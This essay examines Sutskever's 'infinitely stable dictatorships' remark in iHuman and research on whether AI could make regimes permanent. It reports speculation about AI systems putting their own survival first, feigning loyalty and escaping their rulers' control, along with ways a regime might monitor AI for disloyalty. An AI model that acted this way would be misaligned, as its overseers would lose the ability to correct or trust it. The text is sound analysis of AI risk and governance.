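# Ilya Sutskever's warning that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships"

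## The film and the exact words

Early in *iHuman*, a 2019 documentary on artificial intelligence by the Norwegian director Tonje Hessen Schei, Ilya Sutskever says, "I think AI has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships." He appears to worry that AI could let a dictatorship last forever. Writers on AI and politics have quoted and misquoted the sentence ever since.

At the time, Sutskever was chief scientist of OpenAI, which he had co-founded in late 2015 and which later made ChatGPT. In 2012, as a doctoral student in Toronto, he had built AlexNet, an image-recognition program, with Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton. Its success helped set off the current wave of AI research by persuading much of the field to take up neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month co-founded Safe Superintelligence,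 where he is now chief executive.

### The documentary

*iHuman* had its world premiere on 23 November 2019 at IDFA, the international documentary festival in Amsterdam. The festival's catalogue entry, *iHuman* (2019), gives a running time of 99 minutes and lists Norway and Denmark as the countries of production. The British Council's catalogue entry, *iHuman*, describes the film as "a political thriller about artificial intelligence, power and social control" and lists Sutskever as one of three principal cast members. The others are Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose laboratory developed a type of neural network later used for speech recognition on phones, and Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who studies how much people's online traces reveal about them. Schei also included many shorter interviews, including ones with the technology journalist Kara Swisher, the human rights lawyer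 Philip Alston, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

In an interview at the premiere (Business Doc Europe, *iHuman*, 2019), the director, Schei, hoped that AI would help to cure cancer but thought the challenges "totally outweighed" the benefits, and said that most of the industry's money "goes into spying, brainwashing and killing". These views are relevant to the dictatorship line because Schei and the film's editor, Torkel Gjørv, chose which of Sutskever's sentences to keep and what to put next to them.

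Sutskever's conversations with Schei ran from 2016 to 2019, according to News in Levels' *AI scientist documentary* (2023), which retells the news for learners of English. It is a weak source, and it mistakenly places the creation of ChatGPT in the same years. Still, the dates fit the other facts. OpenAI did not exist before the end of 2015, the finished film screened in Amsterdam in November 2019, and Schei told Business Doc Europe about spending "close to 5 years" inside the AI industry. So Sutskever was speaking at least three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. To illustrate what the company could do, the documentary uses a news clip about a program that writes "coherent and credible stories", probably GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT from February 2019.

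### The passage

The fullest written record of the film is a viewer's transcript that Alberto Piroddi published beneath his essay *iHuman (2019)*. The transcript doesn't name the speakers, but the attribution to Sutskever is safe because the Guardian later released a short film about him that contains the same lines.

Before he gets to dictatorships, Sutskever describes the kind of AI he has in mind, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a computer system that can do any job or task that a human does, but better. He is sure that people will be able to create "completely autonomous beings with their own goals", and he thinks that once these beings are much smarter than humans, it will be very important that their goals "be aligned with our goals". AI researchers use the word "alignment" for making an AI system's goals match those of the people it should serve. He says OpenAI's job is to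 stay at the front of the research and steer it from the start, to "maximize the chance that the future will be good for humans".

He then says AI is "a great thing" because it "will solve all the problems that we have today", and he names employment, disease and poverty. He says it will also create new problems. Fake news will be "a thousand, a million times worse", cyberattacks will become "much more extreme", and there will be "totally automated AI weapons". The sentence about infinitely stable dictatorships comes last in the list. He goes on to predict "dramatically more intelligent systems in 10 or 15 years from now", which he thinks will have an "astronomical" impact on society. He leaves open whether humans will actually benefit, and which of them. If he was speaking between 2016 and 2019, he was predicting these systems for some time between 2026 and 2034.

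"Employment" looks like a slip for "unemployment", but a later part of the film suggests that he may have meant it. A speaker there says that once AGI arrives, humans "will no longer be economically useful for nearly any task", and asks why anyone would hire a person when a computer does the work better and more cheaply. Piroddi doesn't name this speaker either, but the same passage ends with the claim that AGI will "make us obsolete", which Halifax Bloggers' *#LDF2020 Review — iHuman* (2020) attributes to Sutskever. He may therefore have meant that AI would largely end employment. The film doesn't settle whether he misspoke, so a faithful quotation keeps the word.

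The dictatorship sentence is also more cautious than the ones around it. Sutskever says without qualification that AI will solve today's problems, that fake news is going to get worse, and that automated weapons will exist. With dictatorships he switches to "I think" and "has the potential". The "I think" may just be a habit of speech, since he starts the list of dangers with it and uses it again a moment later. "Has the potential" matters more, because it limits the claim to what AI could do, without estimating how probable that is. He uses stronger wording in the next sentence, where he calls the astronomical impact "highly likely".

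Sutskever does not explain what would make a dictatorship so stable, who would run it, or how literally to take "infinitely". One could read his forecast of much more intelligent systems as the start of an explanation, but he does not present it as one, and it is unclear whether the forecast and the warning were next to each other in the interview.

### What the film puts around the line

Straight after Sutskever's questions about who will benefit, the film cuts to a speaker, evidently Kosinski, who talks about data and then his own research. He cites an IBM estimate that the average person left 500 megabytes of digital footprints a day in 2012, and expects the figure to reach 62 gigabytes by 2025. He says that with enough of this material (Facebook likes, credit card records, search histories), an algorithm can predict what people will do and work out intimate facts about them, and that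 whoever has the algorithm can use it to manipulate them. The film then moves on to Brexit and to Cambridge Analytica, the data firm that used information from millions of Facebook profiles to target American voters.

The film connects Sutskever's warning to Kosinski's examples only through an editor's cut. The cut suggests an explanation that Sutskever left out, which is that dictators will last because they will know everything about everybody. He may agree, but Kosinski's examples come from advertising and elections, where the people doing the manipulating can still lose.

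By this point the film's audience has also heard the word "dictatorship". In the opening minutes a speaker predicts that AI will turn out either better for people than anything before it or worse. People could use it to cure diseases, deal with climate change and lift everybody out of poverty, or to set up "a brutal global dictatorship with unprecedented surveillance and inequality and suffering". The speaker is almost certainly Tegmark, who teaches at MIT and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for the safe use of powerful technology. In Amara's transcript of his 2018 TED talk, *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he uses the same phrase with two nouns swapped, warning of a "brutal, global dictatorship with unprecedented inequality, surveillance and suffering". Other lines match as well. Just before the warning, the voice in the film defines intelligence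 as the ability to accomplish goals, which is nearly how Tegmark words it in the talk. The identification rests on phrasing alone, but much of the phrasing matches.

Sutskever's passage repeats a contrast that Tegmark draws a little earlier in the film, between an end to disease and poverty on one side and dictatorship on the other. Their warnings differ in the details. Tegmark describes a single global dictatorship and stresses how cruel and unequal it would be. Sutskever speaks of dictatorships in the plural and says only that they would be stable.

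Much later, the film turns to China. Speakers say that the social credit system rates people partly on whether they have criticised the authorities, and that those with low ratings may find out only when they try to buy a plane ticket or enrol a child in school. One speaker says that the government means "to socially engineer a dissent-free society". A researcher then describes Xinjiang, the north-western region where Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims make up more than half the population. The police there use a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which produces lists of people for political re-education. They also use face-recognition cameras, checkpoints, body scanners and QR codes outside people's homes.

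These scenes are the closest *iHuman* comes to a detailed example of an authoritarian government using AI. They are about how far repression reaches now, and nobody in them argues that it will keep the government in power longer. In Piroddi's transcript, only Sutskever talks about how long such rule might last.

Near the end he warns of a different danger, this time with reasons. He says the beliefs and desires of the first AGIs will matter enormously, and that if they are not programmed correctly, natural selection will favour systems that "prioritize their own survival above all else". (Business Doc Europe quotes this line under his name.) Such systems could be dangerous without hating anyone. Humans are fond of animals, but "when the time comes to build a highway between two cities" they don't ask the animals for permission. They build it because it matters to them. He thinks truly autonomous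 AGIs would "by default" have the same relationship with humans. In his TED talk, Tegmark makes the same point using the example of the West African black rhino, which people wiped out without being "evil rhinoceros haters".

Sutskever adds that a race to build AGI first would leave less time to make sure it cares about humans, and that several countries should therefore build it together. He says, "The future is going to be good for the AIs, regardless", and that it would be nice if it were good for humans too.

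Sutskever's highway comparison concerns machines that pursue their own goals and push humanity aside, including its rulers. A dictatorship in the ordinary sense is run by people, so the comparison shouldn't be read as his argument about dictatorships. Most of the film separates the comparison from his remark about dictatorships, and he does not connect them.

### The Guardian's re-edit

On 2 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT's release, the Guardian published *Ilya: the AI scientist shaping the world*, a short film that draws on the *iHuman* interviews. It opens with the passage about problems old and new, so the dictatorship sentence comes almost at once. The sentence no longer comes between Tegmark and Kosinski, and the film follows the passage with a news report that more than 1,300 technology leaders and researchers want a pause in the development of AI. It then shows more clips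 from 2023 about ChatGPT and a Microsoft study that called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI.

The news in the film dates from four to seven years after the interviews. Sutskever was not commenting on ChatGPT or joining the call for a pause, though a viewer who doesn't know the dates could easily think so.

A transcript of the short by another viewer differs from Piroddi's text of the documentary at several points:

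| | *iHuman* (2019) | Guardian short (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news | "a thousand, a million times worse" | "a million times worse" |
| Weapons | "You will have totally automated AI weapons" | "we will have totally automated AI weapons" |
| Dictatorships | "has the potential to create infinitely stable dictatorships" | the same |
| What comes next | forecast of more intelligent systems | news report on the call for a pause |
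| When those systems arrive | "in 10 or 15 years from now" | no date |
| Who races to build AGI | "multiple kings" | "multiple teams" |

The most important change is that the short omits the timeframe of ten or fifteen years. It keeps the forecast of dramatically more intelligent systems but places it several minutes away from the remark about dictatorships. There may be an innocent reason for the omission, since a viewer in 2023 could not have known which year Sutskever was counting from. But without the timeframe, the forecast sounds more immediate than it did in 2019, especially after a run of headlines about GPT-4.

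The short also has material that Piroddi's transcript lacks. Sutskever says that AGI might come fairly soon or might take much longer, and that the chance of it coming soon is "high enough that we should take it seriously". He also compares machine learning with evolution at some length, saying that in both, a simple process repeated many times produces something too complex to understand easily. If all of this comes from the 2016 to 2019 sessions, Schei had more of Sutskever on tape than appears in the documentary.

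### How far to trust the wording

Both texts are viewers' transcripts, and neither is reliable enough to settle a disputed word. "Multiple kings" is almost certainly a mishearing of "multiple teams". The error could mislead readers, because a race between kings to build AGI would seem to connect that passage to the one about dictatorships. Piroddi's text has similar errors, such as power that people "seed" to governments, where the speaker must have said "cede". The difference over fake news could also be a mishearing, or the Guardian's editors could have cut two words.

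The dictatorship sentence is better supported. The two transcripts follow different edits but agree on it word for word. Before the Guardian short existed, the reviewer in One Room With View's *iHuman review* (2020) also listed fake news, cyberattacks and AI weapons in Sutskever's order and ended on "watertight dictatorships". The film's soundtrack is the authority for finer details, such as a pause or a stress on "infinitely". Anyone who checks it should say which version they used, since Roco Films, the American distributor, lists cuts of 90 and 60 minutes and the festival showed one of 99.

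The film's soundtrack contains only what Schei and Gjørv kept of the interview. Neither the date of the interview nor the uncut answer is public. In Piroddi's transcript, Sutskever begins the list of dangers with "I think that" and breaks off. He may have been searching for words, or the break may be a cut between two pieces of tape. He may have gone on to explain what would make a dictatorship infinitely stable, in a passage that was edited out, or he may equally have moved on without explaining it.

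## What "infinitely stable dictatorship" means

Sutskever did not define his phrase in the film, so testing the claim first requires deciding what it means. A dictatorship is rule by one person or a small group whom no one else can lawfully check or remove. Totalitarianism is narrower. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes it as a kind of autocracy marked by "enforced subservience of the entire populace to the state". Many dictators want political obedience but leave people's work, religion and family life mostly alone. Sutskever's phrase covers them too, so a dictatorship could be infinitely stable without being especially cruel.

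A stable regime recovers from shocks such as a famine, a mutiny or the death of its leader, much as a marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged. A regime can last a long time without being stable in this sense. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years, which may mean that the regime recovers well, or just that nothing strong enough has hit it yet. Luck alone would produce some long-lived regimes. If a hundred dictatorships each had a 2% chance of falling every year, about 22 would still be in power after 75 years.

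A country can be ruled by dictators for centuries without any of their regimes being stable, if each dictator overthrows the one before. Sutskever talked about dictatorships that AI could "create", so he presumably meant particular regimes rather than dictatorship as a form of government. He could have meant new regimes, or existing ones that AI would make far more durable.

### Three readings of "infinitely"

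Taken literally, an infinitely stable dictatorship would never end, and physics rules that out. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* that AGI could keep an institution going for millions and perhaps trillions of years, but they expect it to stop when the usable resources run out. A regime that stayed on Earth would have only one or two billion years before the ageing Sun killed off all complex life.

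"Infinitely" may also just be emphasis, as when people call a queue endless. In that case, Sutskever meant that AI could keep dictators in power for a very long time. This is easy to believe but hard to test, because "very long" could mean sixty years or six thousand.

He may instead have meant a dictatorship with no foreseeable internal cause of collapse, such as a coup, an uprising or a quarrel over the succession. An invasion or an asteroid could still end it. Finnveden and colleagues describe nearly the same thing when they argue that AGI-based institutions could pursue their goals "until an external source stops them". They argue that such an institution could last millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers also agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Sutskever spoke of "dictatorships", in the plural. If there were several, each would be an outside threat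 to the others, and freedom from internal collapse is the most that any of them could achieve alone.

### Putting numbers on it

The hazard rate is the chance that a regime still in power at the start of a year falls during that year. Counting only falls with internal causes gives "no foreseeable internal cause" an exact meaning.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a regime has a constant 2% chance of falling each year. It would last 50 years on average (1 divided by 0.02). Its chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about 2 in a billion.

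AI could help a dictator considerably without making the regime likely to last 1,000 years. If AI permanently cut the regime's annual chance of falling to 1%, the average lifespan would double to 100 years, but the chance of lasting 1,000 years would still be only about 4 in 100,000. For an even chance of lasting that long, the annual chance of falling would have to be about 0.07%. Any constant chance above zero, however low, means the regime eventually falls.

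The result is very different if the rate keeps falling. Let it start at 2% and halve every ten years. The regime has an 18% chance of falling in its first decade. If it survives, it has a chance of about 10% of falling in the second and about 5% in the third. The danger shrinks so quickly that the regime has about a 67% chance of never falling at all. (If the rate slides down smoothly instead of dropping once a decade, the figure is about 75%.)

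The hazard rate has to fall fast enough, though. Suppose it is 1 in 50 in the first year, 1 in 51 in the second, 1 in 52 in the third, and so on. The regime gets safer every year, yet its chance of surviving *T* years is 49/(49 + *T*), which goes to zero as *T* grows. A regime whose hazard rate always stays below 100% has some chance of lasting forever only if the yearly rates add up to a finite number. They add up to 0.4 when the rate halves every ten years, but their sum grows without limit in the slower example here.

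| Yearly chance of falling | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of never falling |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, constant | about 2 in a billion | 0 |
| 1%, constant | about 4 in 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.07%, constant | about 50% | 0 |
| 1 in 50, then 1 in 51, 1 in 52 ... | about 5% | 0 |
| 2%, halving every ten years | about 67% | about 67% |

On this reading, Sutskever's claim is that AI could quickly and continually lower the internal hazard rate, which is much stronger than saying that AI helps dictators. A regime would not need to be very safe at first. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant group might first invest in enough stability to last a few decades, then use that time to extend its expected life to a few hundred years.

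Outside dangers would remain, but they could be small. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or ending civilisation for good. A regime that faced only this danger would last about a million years on average, which for the people living under it would be little different from "infinitely".

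### Related ideas

80,000 Hours uses "stable totalitarianism" for a totalitarian regime that stays in power for centuries, millennia or forever. The term overlaps with Sutskever's phrase but excludes dictatorships that don't try to control people's private lives. It also defines stability by how long a regime lasts, so one that survived five centuries by luck would qualify.

Lock-in is a much broader concept. Finnveden and colleagues consider a feature of the long-term future locked in once the uncertainty about how it will turn out has shrunk a great deal. By this definition, human extinction and a permanent guarantee of basic rights are both lock-ins. An infinitely stable dictatorship would lock in who holds power but might leave a lot else open. For example, the ruler could still change the official religion.

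An AI-assisted coup is a way of gaining power, which is different from keeping it. A general who takes a capital with autonomous weapons may lose it within a month, and a dictator already in office can benefit from AI without a coup.

Better alignment would make AI systems less likely to take over and rule on their own behalf, as in Sutskever's highway comparison. But it could make a human dictatorship more stable, because the dictator's machines would reliably obey.

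### Four test cases

Immortality alone wouldn't make a dictatorship infinitely stable, because a dictator who doesn't age can still lose a power struggle. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about 4 years longer without ageing. If other threats created a 2% chance each year of losing power, a ruler who never aged would last 50 years on average.

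Suppose the ruler dies but leaves an AI in charge of the army and the police, with orders to carry on as before. 80,000 Hours presents this as a picture of "truly stable totalitarianism". Calling it a dictatorship stretches the word, since the dictator is dead, but it still seems right because one person's wishes govern everybody and no one can lawfully overrule them. When something happens that the ruler never thought of, the AI has to interpret its orders. If its interpretations drift far enough from anything the ruler wanted, it has become an AI ruling on its own behalf.

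A company that controls the only AGI is a monopoly, not a dictatorship, as long as courts and regulators can overrule its managers. It becomes a dictatorship if the AGI gives the managers more power than the state has. How stable it would be depends partly on whether rivals can catch up. Stuart Russell testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and an ever larger lead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). If he is right, the threat from competitors would shrink over time, though the managers could still turn on each other.

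A democracy with an unchangeable constitution could be as stable as any of these, but it is not a dictatorship as long as voters can dismiss the people who govern them. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting. But if the constitution also permanently fixed who may stand for office, elections could continue for centuries without anyone being able to remove the ruling group.

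### What Sutskever has said elsewhere

Sutskever had used the word "dictatorship" in writing by September 2017, during the years when Schei was interviewing him. OpenAI was still a nonprofit, and its founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the money for AGI. Musk, a co-founder and the main donor, had written that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. On 20 September Sutskever emailed Musk and Sam Altman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's chief executive, under the heading "Honest Thoughts". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, also signed the email. OpenAI (2024) published it while Musk was suing the company.

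Sutskever and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". By this they meant a dictatorship by a person who controlled an AGI. The proposed terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and they told him it was "a bad idea to create a structure where you could become a dictator". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could also create one. They did not mention any existing autocracy.

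The email also comes closer than the film to explaining why such power might last. Sutskever and Brockman expected Musk to keep absolute control as AGI approached, whatever he intended at the time. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power, but they disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI, the company would be "much more important than any individual". By that reasoning, the threat of a walkout, which restrains most bosses, would stop working. This is only one check on one company, and they did not say how long Musk's control might last.

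In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk suggested passing it to his children. Altman was testifying against an opponent about a conversation almost nine years earlier, so the wording may be unreliable. But if it is roughly right, the founders were discussing succession during the 2017 negotiations.

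Sutskever described something like the opposite of a dictatorship in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* (2020), released about six months after the film's premiere. In his ideal world, an AGI would be the chief executive and humanity the board. The people of each country or city would vote on what their AGI should do and could always fire it. He said he would find it "trivial" to give up control of an AGI himself, and that having such power sounded "terrifying".

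By 2025 Sutskever expected less of whoever ends up in charge of AGI. Under oath in Musk's lawsuit on 1 October, he said that this person would most likely be "very good with the way of power". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the position, and compared the choice to "choosing between different politicians". He did not say whether anyone could remove the person in charge of AGI, as voters in a democracy can remove politicians.

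At the trial, Sutskever testified for about an hour on 11 May 2026, mainly about Altman. According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed writing a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Neither these reports nor WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* mentions any testimony from him about dictatorship or how long someone might hold power.

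His most relevant remarks on duration come from a November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to make very powerful AI go well. "The whole problem is the power," Sutskever said. He wanted some kind of cap on the most powerful superintelligence but didn't know how to impose one, and he thought several such AIs would most likely appear at about the same time. Turning to the long run, he said that political structures change because they "have a shelf life". In his view, a new form of government works for a while and then stops working.

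Sutskever's interview remark that governments have a shelf life counts against reading "infinitely" literally, because he was talking about a world that already has powerful AIs. The remark also fits badly with the idea of a regime that nothing inside it can bring down. One could reconcile it with the warning by saying that AI is dangerous because it might remove this normal shelf life. But Sutskever made no such exception in the interview, and he may have changed his mind since the film.

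These statements are better evidence for what Sutskever means by "dictatorship" than for what he means by "infinitely". In 2017 he applied the first word to anyone who controls AGI and answers to nobody, including the head of a company, so it would be a mistake to read the film's sentence as a remark about existing autocracies alone. The email gives some support for reading "infinitely" as describing a regime with no internal cause of collapse, because Sutskever feared that Musk's colleagues would no longer be able to restrain Musk. But he may almost as easily have used the word loosely, for emphasis. He does not refer to the film's sentence in any of these statements.

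## Whether AI could make a dictatorship permanent

Sutskever gave no argument for his warning in the film. Most of the reasoning that could support it comes from Stephen Clare's 2024 guide for 80,000 Hours and the report on AGI and lock-in by Finnveden and colleagues. These writers argue that dictatorships have ended from a few recurring causes, that AI could remove each of these causes, and that AI could then keep a regime's goals from changing for as long as its machines run. The claim that a dictatorship could be "infinitely" stable depends mostly on the last step. Without it, AI might still help dictatorships last longer, but each would eventually turn into something else.

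### How dictatorships have ended

Clare names three causes. The first is foreign pressure, as when enemy armies brought down Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. The second is resistance at home, from rival factions or the public. The third is the succession problem, in which a harsh leader dies or steps down and the regime softens or collapses. Clare cites the Soviet Union, which broke up six years after Mikhail Gorbachev took over. Clare says Soviet rule in Russia lasted 79 years, but it lasted 74, from 1917 to 1991. The error doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on no such regime having kept its form for much more than a century.

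The causes overlap. According to the economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people abroad were visibly "richer and happier". This foreign pressure didn't require military force, and it might have made even an ageless Soviet leader lose faith.

Resistance at home includes both coups by insiders and protests by everybody else. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that coups ended roughly a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Of the regimes that fell from 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests 23%. *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) says that regime insiders oust most authoritarian leaders. These findings are compatible because a palace coup may replace the ruler and leave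 the regime in place.

None of this history suggests that dictatorships are naturally permanent. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, thinks people get that idea from novels. He had often heard (and made) the argument that dictatorship is an "absorbing state", which countries can enter but not leave, but in *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* he points out that *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is no evidence that a society like Orwell's could exist, let alone last. In reality, Robespierre fell to his own colleagues within a year, the worst of Stalinism ended with Stalin, and most Latin American dictatorships gave way to democracies.

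One commenter replied that Stalin and Mao were extreme cases, so one would expect milder successors by chance. This is a good reply, and Communist parties also kept power after both deaths. Some of Armstrong's examples therefore show only that dictatorships can soften. He also conceded that advanced surveillance might make an Orwellian state possible, and that a world government would have no better-run neighbours to keep up with. He refutes a bad reason for believing that a dictatorship could be permanent, but not the separate argument from AI.

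### Removing the causes

A state with much better AI than its foreign rivals could conquer them or threaten them into obedience. Clare adds that it could then monitor everyone else's technology so that nobody caught up. But rivals may have the same technology, and at most one state can dominate all the others. Surveillance systems are available to many more states. By 2020, according to Frantz and colleagues, the Chinese firm Huawei had already deployed them in more than a dozen authoritarian countries. Many dictatorships could therefore use AI to guard against threats at home, though any of them might still lose a war.

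*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes two ways rivals might disappear. The major powers might agree to a world government to manage very fast technological change, or one country might outgrow the rest. If growth keeps accelerating, a small head start becomes a large one. In the paper's toy example, two economies follow the same curve, e to the power of *t*², but one is a single unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. But a rival who sees this coming has a reason to attack early, as MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge, and real rivals can also steal designs.

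Even a brutal dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and supporters can desert. An automated army and police force would remove this check. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers a worst case in which AI and robots do nearly all the work, so that production and military power no longer depend on a country's population. A general strike would then achieve nothing. Carvalho calls this scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

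Surveillance could stop resistance before protests begin. Dragu and Lupu (2022), in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, used game theory to model a government and an opposition that both have digital tools and anticipate each other's moves. In their model, better technology leads authoritarian governments to do more "preventive repression", such as censorship and surveillance, which keeps opposition groups from growing. They illustrate this with Egypt, where Mubarak's government used such tools poorly and fell in 2011, while Sisi's government uses them widely and has faced no comparable movement. The example is consistent with the model, but it covers only one country, and Dragu and Lupu say only that repression "may be part of the reason".

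The East German Stasi had about one spy for every 66 citizens. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning a human-level AI to watch every person day and night. In 2022, renting eight chips that together probably matched the computing speed of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. That is about $88,000 a year for each person watched, more than most people earn. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At that rate, the cost would fall to between about $300 and $15,000 a year after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch everybody so closely, since it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power.

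A ruler can watch people without understanding them, though. Dictators often know little about what their citizens think because, as Frantz and colleagues note, frightened people keep their views to themselves. Officials have the same reason to hide failures, and an AI trained on their reports would learn false information. AI could help by reading messages that people never meant the ruler to see, but it can also add mistakes. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) found in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that the policing platform in Xinjiang combines advanced cameras with crude rules for deciding whom to detain, and treats facial expressions, among other things, as signs of criminality.

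Such mistakes might not bring a regime down. A ruler who depends on human supporters may fall after misjudging them, but one with obedient robots could detain thousands of harmless people and stay in power. Bad information would remain dangerous to the regime mainly in dealings with other armed states, which is another reason its survival depends so much on whether any exist.

The succession problem looks easiest to solve, since software doesn't age. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. This would work only if the copies kept pursuing the ruler's goals.

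### Keeping the goals fixed

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed account of how goals might stay fixed for millions of years. They first consider how a regime could store its goals. A constitution or a holy book leaves many questions open, because nobody can ask the people who wrote it what they would have thought about a new invention. An AI that had spent a long time learning exactly what a ruler wanted could answer such questions. If scientists learned to emulate human brains on computers, a regime could even store the ruler's mind and consult it.

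Digital error correction almost eliminates the decay of stored data. If each copy of a digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong before the next check, the chance of losing the digit is about 3 in a million with a majority vote among three copies, and about 1 in 100 million with five. Similar methods protect calculations. The hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so it doubles when the number of operations rises from a million to a trillion. These estimates assume that errors occur independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside, so the regime would also need copies in many distant places.

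Carrying out the stored wishes would then require AGI that is aligned with them. Finnveden and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build this, but they think a dominant regime would face a relatively easy version of the problem. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban any faster competitor. The alignment wouldn't have to be perfect either, since a ruler might prefer an AI that shared most of their values to generations of human heirs.

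Error correction can't stop an aligned system from changing its mind as it learns about the world. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose a set of checks:

- For an important decision, the regime starts up several copies of the original AI, which have had no time to drift, and explains the situation to each in a different way. Random differences between them then cancel out in a vote.
- Systems that need long experience work under supervisors that have less of it.
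- The regime keeps testing its systems in simulated crises and, if the technology allows, reads their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

It is hard to tell drift from learning. If an experienced copy reaches a conclusion that would have shocked the original, it may have been corrupted or may have understood something. A regime that feared change enough could avoid the question by keeping its systems away from troubling arguments, or by halting philosophy and even technology. Carvalho opens his essay with Edmund Burke's warning that a state with no means of changing has no means of preserving itself. That is a serious objection when a state has competitors, because they would overtake it. Finnveden and colleagues reply, in effect, that a regime with no competitors could stagnate without being overtaken, although it might then never develop the technology to leave Earth before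 the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

Finally, a dominant regime could defend itself against disruption. It could survive a volcanic winter on nuclear power, rebuild after local disasters from its distant copies, and outnumber any rebels with loyal machines. Apart from alien civilisations, the main uncertainty Finnveden and colleagues mention here is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage in a world with one centre of power than in one with many.

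They consider the steps on storage and defence solid and the step on carrying out intentions less certain. They are especially confident that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since a completely stagnant one could do so. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They are judging what is feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it. Clare recommends their report as the best or fullest treatment of the subject, as do MacAskill and Moorhouse. The three works therefore largely share one argument, and their agreement adds less support than three independent analyses would.

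### The need for obedient AI

The argument so far assumes that AI obeys the ruler, whereas Sutskever's highway comparison concerns AI that doesn't. If nobody solves alignment, a dictator who hands the army to AGI will probably lose control of it. Permanent dictatorship and runaway AI are therefore partly alternatives, because the same AI system could hardly escape its ruler and also enforce that ruler's wishes forever. Sutskever could still consistently fear both, since nobody knows whether researchers will solve alignment.

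In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. He says that AI agents can move across borders and can only simulate loyalty to a nation or party. In his view, no state can jail or frighten them, so the threats that work on citizens would fail against them. He adds that AI-driven automation would leave the regime with many redundant and resentful citizens.

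Veitch argues persuasively that a secret police that rules by fear would have no hold over AI that nobody has managed to align. His point about loyalty is weaker, because a regime needs its machines to follow orders reliably and may not care whether they feel anything. Resentful citizens would be much less dangerous to a ruler with an automated army than to one who still depended on them. Veitch expects AI to prove "unalignable", whereas Finnveden and colleagues expect that enough time and effort would solve at least the easier version of the problem. Neither side has evidence from AGI-level systems to settle this. If Veitch is right, machines may replace the dictator as rulers, which would hardly be better for the citizens.

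### Evidence from existing regimes

Frantz and other political scientists built an index of digital repression in dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, using six expert ratings of such things as internet shutdowns and social media monitoring. They tracked changes within each regime, comparing each year's protests with the previous year's repression and controlling for factors such as population and how long the leader had ruled. More digital repression was associated with a lower risk of protest. In Cambodia, which stepped up its controls after a disputed election in 2013, anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017.

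The three researchers also looked at how long regimes survive, which is closer to Sutskever's claim. More digital repression was associated with more durable dictatorships, but the link was "relatively small and statistically insignificant". In another comparison, reported by Democracy Digest, they found that the typical dictatorship ruled for about 10 years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then. This can't show that technology caused the increase, because the later group includes regimes such as North Korea's and Cuba's, which were decades old before they had much digital technology, and because much else in world politics changed after the Cold War.

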